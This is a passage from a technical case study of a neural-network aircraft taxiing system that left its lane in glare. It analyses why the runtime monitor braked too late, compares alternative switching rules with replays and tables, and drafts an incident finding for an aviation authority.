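Offset when braking starts: 0.40 + 3.5 × 1.045 = 4.06 m

Distance needed to stop: 10² / (2 × 2) = 25 m

Further drift while braking: 25 × sin 6° = 2.61 m

Final offset: 4.06 + 2.61 = 6.67 m

In the first second of braking, the aircraft rolls 9 m and drifts 0.94 m, which takes it to 5.00 m. The backup doesn't steer, so the heading stays at 6°.

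If the backup had braked at −4.5 s, the aircraft would have stopped at 0.40 + 2.61 = 3.01 m. Braking could have kept it within the limit until −2.6 s, when it was 2.39 m out. The monitor therefore had 1.9 s to act after the jump in disagreement, but it took 3.5 s.

### With only an alarm log

A bare alarm log would contain three lines: offset alarm and backup on at −1.0 s, limit crossed at 0 s, stopped at +4.0 s. An investigator who knew the speed and the braking rate could work out the 6° heading from the 0.94 m of drift in the last second, but couldn't tell from the log why the aircraft was pointing that way, because a gust, a slow steering motor and a wrong command would all leave the same three lines.

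The log would support the conclusion that the backup started too late for its brakes to stop the aircraft in time. One possible repair is to fit stronger brakes, but they would have to deliver about 5.6 m/s², nearly three times what the present brakes deliver. A faster steering motor could help if the aircraft responded too slowly to a correction. The cheapest repair is to lower the alarm threshold from 4 m to, say, 2 m. That would have worked on this run, but it would also stop every aircraft that strays 2 m from the line for a harmless reason.

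### Three replays

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Berkeley and Boeing researchers diagnosed a real taxiing network by replay. In over 4,000 simulated runs, the aircraft met its tracking requirement only 55% of the time and left the runway in 9% of runs. Surprisingly, it did badly between 2 and 3 p.m. under clear skies, when the images were bright and clear. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow moved across the image in the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon swings in performance disappeared. They also replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading. Every failing case they retested then passed, so the fault lay in the network, not the steering law.

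The investigators first replay the glare event unchanged, and the simulated path and commands match the recording. They then change one thing at a time and run each version 100 times with different sensor noise.

| Replay | Typical largest offset | Runs beyond 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6.7 m | 100 of 100 |
| Clean images, same switching rule | 0.4 m | 0 of 100 |
| Glare, but braking from −4.5 s | 3.0 m | 0 of 100 |
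| Glare, same switching rule, faster steering actuators | 6.7 m | 100 of 100 |

The violation required both glare and late switching. The second row has the late switching rule without the glare, the third has the glare without the late switching rule, and both are safe. The actuators were irrelevant. They promptly carried out the network's commands, which were wrong, so faster actuators would only have turned the aircraft off course sooner.

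The disagreement jumped when the aircraft was only 0.40 m out, and it stayed near 0.1° in the clean-image replay, so the drift alone does not explain it.

These conclusions hold for this speed and this backup. A lower speed would also have kept the aircraft within the limit, and a backup that steered back towards the line while braking might have. The investigators have found only two of the necessary causes.

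### A different repair

The confidence record changes the choice of repair because it shows that a usable warning existed 3.5 seconds before the monitor acted.

The simplest rule would be to brake whenever the images look wrong or the networks disagree, but a taxiing aircraft that stops at every patch of glare blocks a runway. EASA's Concept Paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, describes a landing system that works in roughly this way, disabling its outputs when it detects unfamiliar input or high uncertainty. It can do so because it assists a pilot, who can carry on without it.

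*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) tested a rule of this kind on a simulated aircraft with a 6 m limit. The aircraft's network was trained only on clear mornings and then exposed to rain and snow. A monitor started the brakes when the images became too unfamiliar, using a threshold calibrated on 100 runs. With a permitted risk of 10%, the aircraft never broke its limit, and more than 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have failed. The other stops, fewer than a fifth, were unnecessary. That is a good result, but the test deliberately included bad weather, and the unnecessary share would probably be much higher in ordinary service, where failures are rarer.

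A rule that combines disagreement with distance should cause fewer such stops. The table compares four rules on the recorded run, including on a wet surface where the maximum deceleration is only 1.5 m/s².

| Brake when | Braking starts | Stops at, dry | Stops at, wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset reaches 4 m (the old rule) | −1.0 s | 6.7 m | 7.5 m |
| Offset reaches 2 m | −2.9 s | 4.7 m | 5.6 m |
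| Predicted stopping point reaches 4 m | −3.5 s | 4.1 m | 4.9 m |
| Offset is at least 1 m and disagreement has exceeded 1° for half a second | −3.9 s | 3.6 m | 4.5 m |

The last rule triggers braking earliest, but it doesn't trigger when an aircraft holds the centreline through glare or when one strays 2 m while its networks agree. The half-second wait filters out single bad frames, and its length has to suit the speed and the limit. One of He and Schumann's rules for switching between networks requires poor image quality to last ten seconds. On this run the glare began six seconds before the crossing, so a ten-second wait would have been too long to help.

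The safety argument can't rest on disagreement alone, because all five networks might make the same mistake. The third rule covers that case because it doesn't use the networks. It predicts the stopping point by adding the current offset and the drift expected during braking, so it accounts for heading. Cofer's demonstration also triggered its interventions on a predicted position. The designer should therefore adopt the last two rules together and brake when either condition is met. The predicted stopping point then supports the safety argument, and disagreement adds about half a metre of room on a run like this one.

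Sinha and colleagues go further and adjust the normal steering so that a safe stop is always available. That would prevent the aircraft from reaching a state where braking is too late, but it requires redesigning the controller.

A new switching rule is the safer first step because it leaves the network's commands unchanged until the monitor intervenes. Retraining the network on images with glare is worth doing later, but retraining can also lower the success rate. In the Berkeley and Boeing study, a new training set of the same size raised the rate from 55% to 82%. When the researchers trained that network further, with extra images of a runway intersection it handled badly, the rate fell to 73%.

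In the meantime, the aircraft can slow down. Cofer's system has a "slow" command between normal running and a halt. At 5 m/s, or about 10 knots, the aircraft stops in 6.25 m and drifts 0.65 m as it does. If it had slowed to that speed when the image check failed at −6.0 s, even the old 4 m rule would have stopped it about 4.7 m out.

### The finding for the authority

The designer should count the event as a failure of the safeguard, even though the monitor did what its designers specified. Denney and Pai (2024) explain why in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, using an invented example about taxiing. An operator lets the learned component stay in control for longer, to clear the runway sooner. The safeguard then fails four times in ten taxi operations, measured against the original requirement. The estimated probability of leaving the runway rises by 49%, although no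 aircraft has left it and the official risk category hasn't changed. A finding should therefore give the authority the counts and the estimated probability as well as the category.

The designer's finding could read as follows.

1. **Event.** The aircraft crossed its 5 m limit at 8 m/s and stopped 6.67 m from the centreline. The backup had started braking one second before the crossing.

2. **Established from recorded data.** Glare took the images outside the operating conditions six seconds before the crossing. The network then steered the aircraft 6° off course. We ran the recorded images through the stored network and obtained the same wrong commands. The steering motor and brakes performed as specified. The monitor followed its rule, and the rule was inadequate. The conclusion that braking at −4.5 s would have prevented the violation needs only the recorded speed, heading and braking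 rate.

3. **Dependent on the simulator.** We infer from simulation that the network would have steered correctly without glare. The simulator reproduced the recorded path and commands, but we have not shown that it reproduces every kind of glare. No violation in 100 clean-image replays is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. We do not know why glare misleads this network, or how often all five networks would make the same error.

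4. **Failed assumption.** The safety case assumed a heading of at most 2° outward when the offset reached 4 m. The actual heading was 6°. The same assumption applies to every aircraft with this monitor.

5. **Interim restriction.** All aircraft of this type will slow to 5 m/s whenever the image check fails.

6. **Proposed change.** The monitor will brake when the predicted stopping point is 4 m from the centreline, or when the offset is at least 1 m and disagreement has exceeded 1° for half a second. The new argument assumes that the predicted stopping point cannot jump from below 4 m to beyond 5 m between two checks. This holds if the nosewheel angle stays below about 10°, which we will enforce as a limit.

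7. **Retesting for safety.** We will test the network, the new monitor and the backup together, in glare of different strengths and directions, on wet and dry surfaces, and with errors in the measured heading. We chose the new thresholds after studying this event, so replaying it does not count as independent evidence.

8. **Retesting for false alarms.** We will apply the new rule to recordings of ordinary runs and count the stops it would have caused in runs that ended safely, with a separate count for runs in glare. The recordings remain valid for this purpose because the network has not changed and the new rule never brakes later than the old one. If 300 glare runs produce no unnecessary stop, the true rate is probably below 1%. We ask the authority to agree the acceptable rate before we begin.
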